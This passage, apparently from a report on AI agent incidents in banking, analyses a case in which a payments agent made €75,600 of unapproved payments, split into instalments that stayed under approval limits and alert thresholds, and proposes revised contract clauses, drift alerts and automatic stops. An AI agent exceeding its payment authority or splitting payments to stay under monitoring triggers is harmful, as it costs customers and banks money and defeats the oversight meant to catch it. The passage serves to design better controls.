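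However, the records also showed four earlier nights, over two weeks, on which the agent had paid out €12,000 in the same way. Even with instalments, the total on each of those days was no more than €17,000, below the €20,000 trigger. Four customers complained, but no three of them within seven days, so the Medium trigger didn't fire either. Northmere's fraud software did not flag the payments, which went to familiar suppliers through the customers' own accounts. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes this weakness in fraud defences that banks built for people, not for agents that use a customer's credentials.

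The agent had therefore paid out €75,600 in all, well above the tolerable loss. The calculation of the 15-minute limit was correct for a single burst of payments, but it assumed that the first wrong payment and the alert would come on the same night.

The earlier payments also meant that Northmere had to report the incident as major under DORA, because it had passed the thresholds for both cost and duration. Including €28,000 for overtime, lawyers and late fees, the incident cost €103,600. Under DORA, neither Ostrel's €4,200 nor the money Northmere later recovered from suppliers reduced that figure. When a bank learns that an incident began before anyone detected it, DORA counts its duration from the first record in the logs, which here was 12 days before the alert.

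The clause that most needs changing is the approval limit, because it applies to each payment separately. The parties could replace it with this one:

> Payments to the same payee within 24 hours count as one payment. The Agent shall obtain the customer's approval before their total exceeds €250.

The payment service would then have let the first €200 payment on each invoice through and held the second. The agent would have paid out about a fifth as much, or roughly €15,000 over the five nights. However, customers who owe one supplier two small invoices on the same day would get extra approval requests. If a month of old records shows 40 such cases a day, that would be tolerable spread among thousands of customers but far too many pages for one duty manager. The service should therefore hold the payment and ask the customer, and page Ostrel only if a payment leaves without approval.

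An agent could still evade the new clause by spreading its instalments over several days, so Northmere also needs a better check on the total. Jouneaux and Cabot's format for agreements includes a drift metric, which measures how much an average changes from one period to the next. Northmere could send an alert whenever a day's unmatched payments exceed the previous day's by €8,000. The total rises by up to €5,000 on an ordinary Monday, after the weekend, but it rose by at least €14,000 on the first bad Monday. The fixed €20,000 trigger should stay, because a slow increase would not set off this alert.

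Two smaller changes would also help. The software should alert Northmere's fraud desk at the same time as Ostrel. The desk was staffed on Saturday night and had the power to stop the agent, but it heard nothing for ten minutes, during which another €6,000 left. The agreement should also require each company to test a new instruction before giving it to the agent, since Northmere's instruction caused this incident.

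### A version for a small supplier

A supplier with 12 employees couldn't keep these promises. Google calculates that a single-site team needs at least eight engineers to keep two always on call without anyone spending more than a quarter of their time on it. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) says the FSB's practices are voluntary and leave room for smaller organisations to take a more proportionate approach. A sensible agreement for this supplier would replace some of the commitments made for staff with automated responses.

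| Clause | Ostrel | Small supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Critical or High alert outside office hours | A person has 10 or 45 minutes to decide | Software stops payments at once, then pages someone |
| Acknowledgement of that alert | 5 or 15 minutes | By 09:00 the next day, including weekends |
| Deputy | A second Ostrel employee | The bank's fraud desk |
| Restart | At any hour, with two approvals | In office hours only, with one approval from each company |
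| Main consequence | Pays for losses after any missed limit | Pays for losses if the automatic stop fails |

On that Saturday, this version would have stopped the agent at 23:40 and contained the harm by 23:42, at a cost of €21,600 instead of €27,600. But every false alarm at night would halt payments until morning. If false alarms are rare, Northmere would do well to ask Ostrel for the immediate stop too.

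The small supplier's promise depends on one piece of software, so the supplier should test it every day with a planted payment from a test account. If the stop works in 299 daily tests in a row, which would take about ten months, the supplier can say with 95% confidence that it works at least 99% of the time. Until then, the bank could set a lower limit on unapproved payments at night.

Someone still has to answer by 09:00, and in a small company the same two people may have to cover every weekend. Related teams at Google often back each other up, and two small suppliers could do the same. The backup would need permission to keep an agent stopped, but not to restart it, so neither supplier would have to understand the other's system in much detail.

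If the bank is the small party, it still has good reason to search for related incidents, even though DORA exempts the smallest financial firms from doing so. Four unnoticed losses of €12,000 would hurt a small bank more than they hurt Northmere, and checking its own payment records once a month would take little work.
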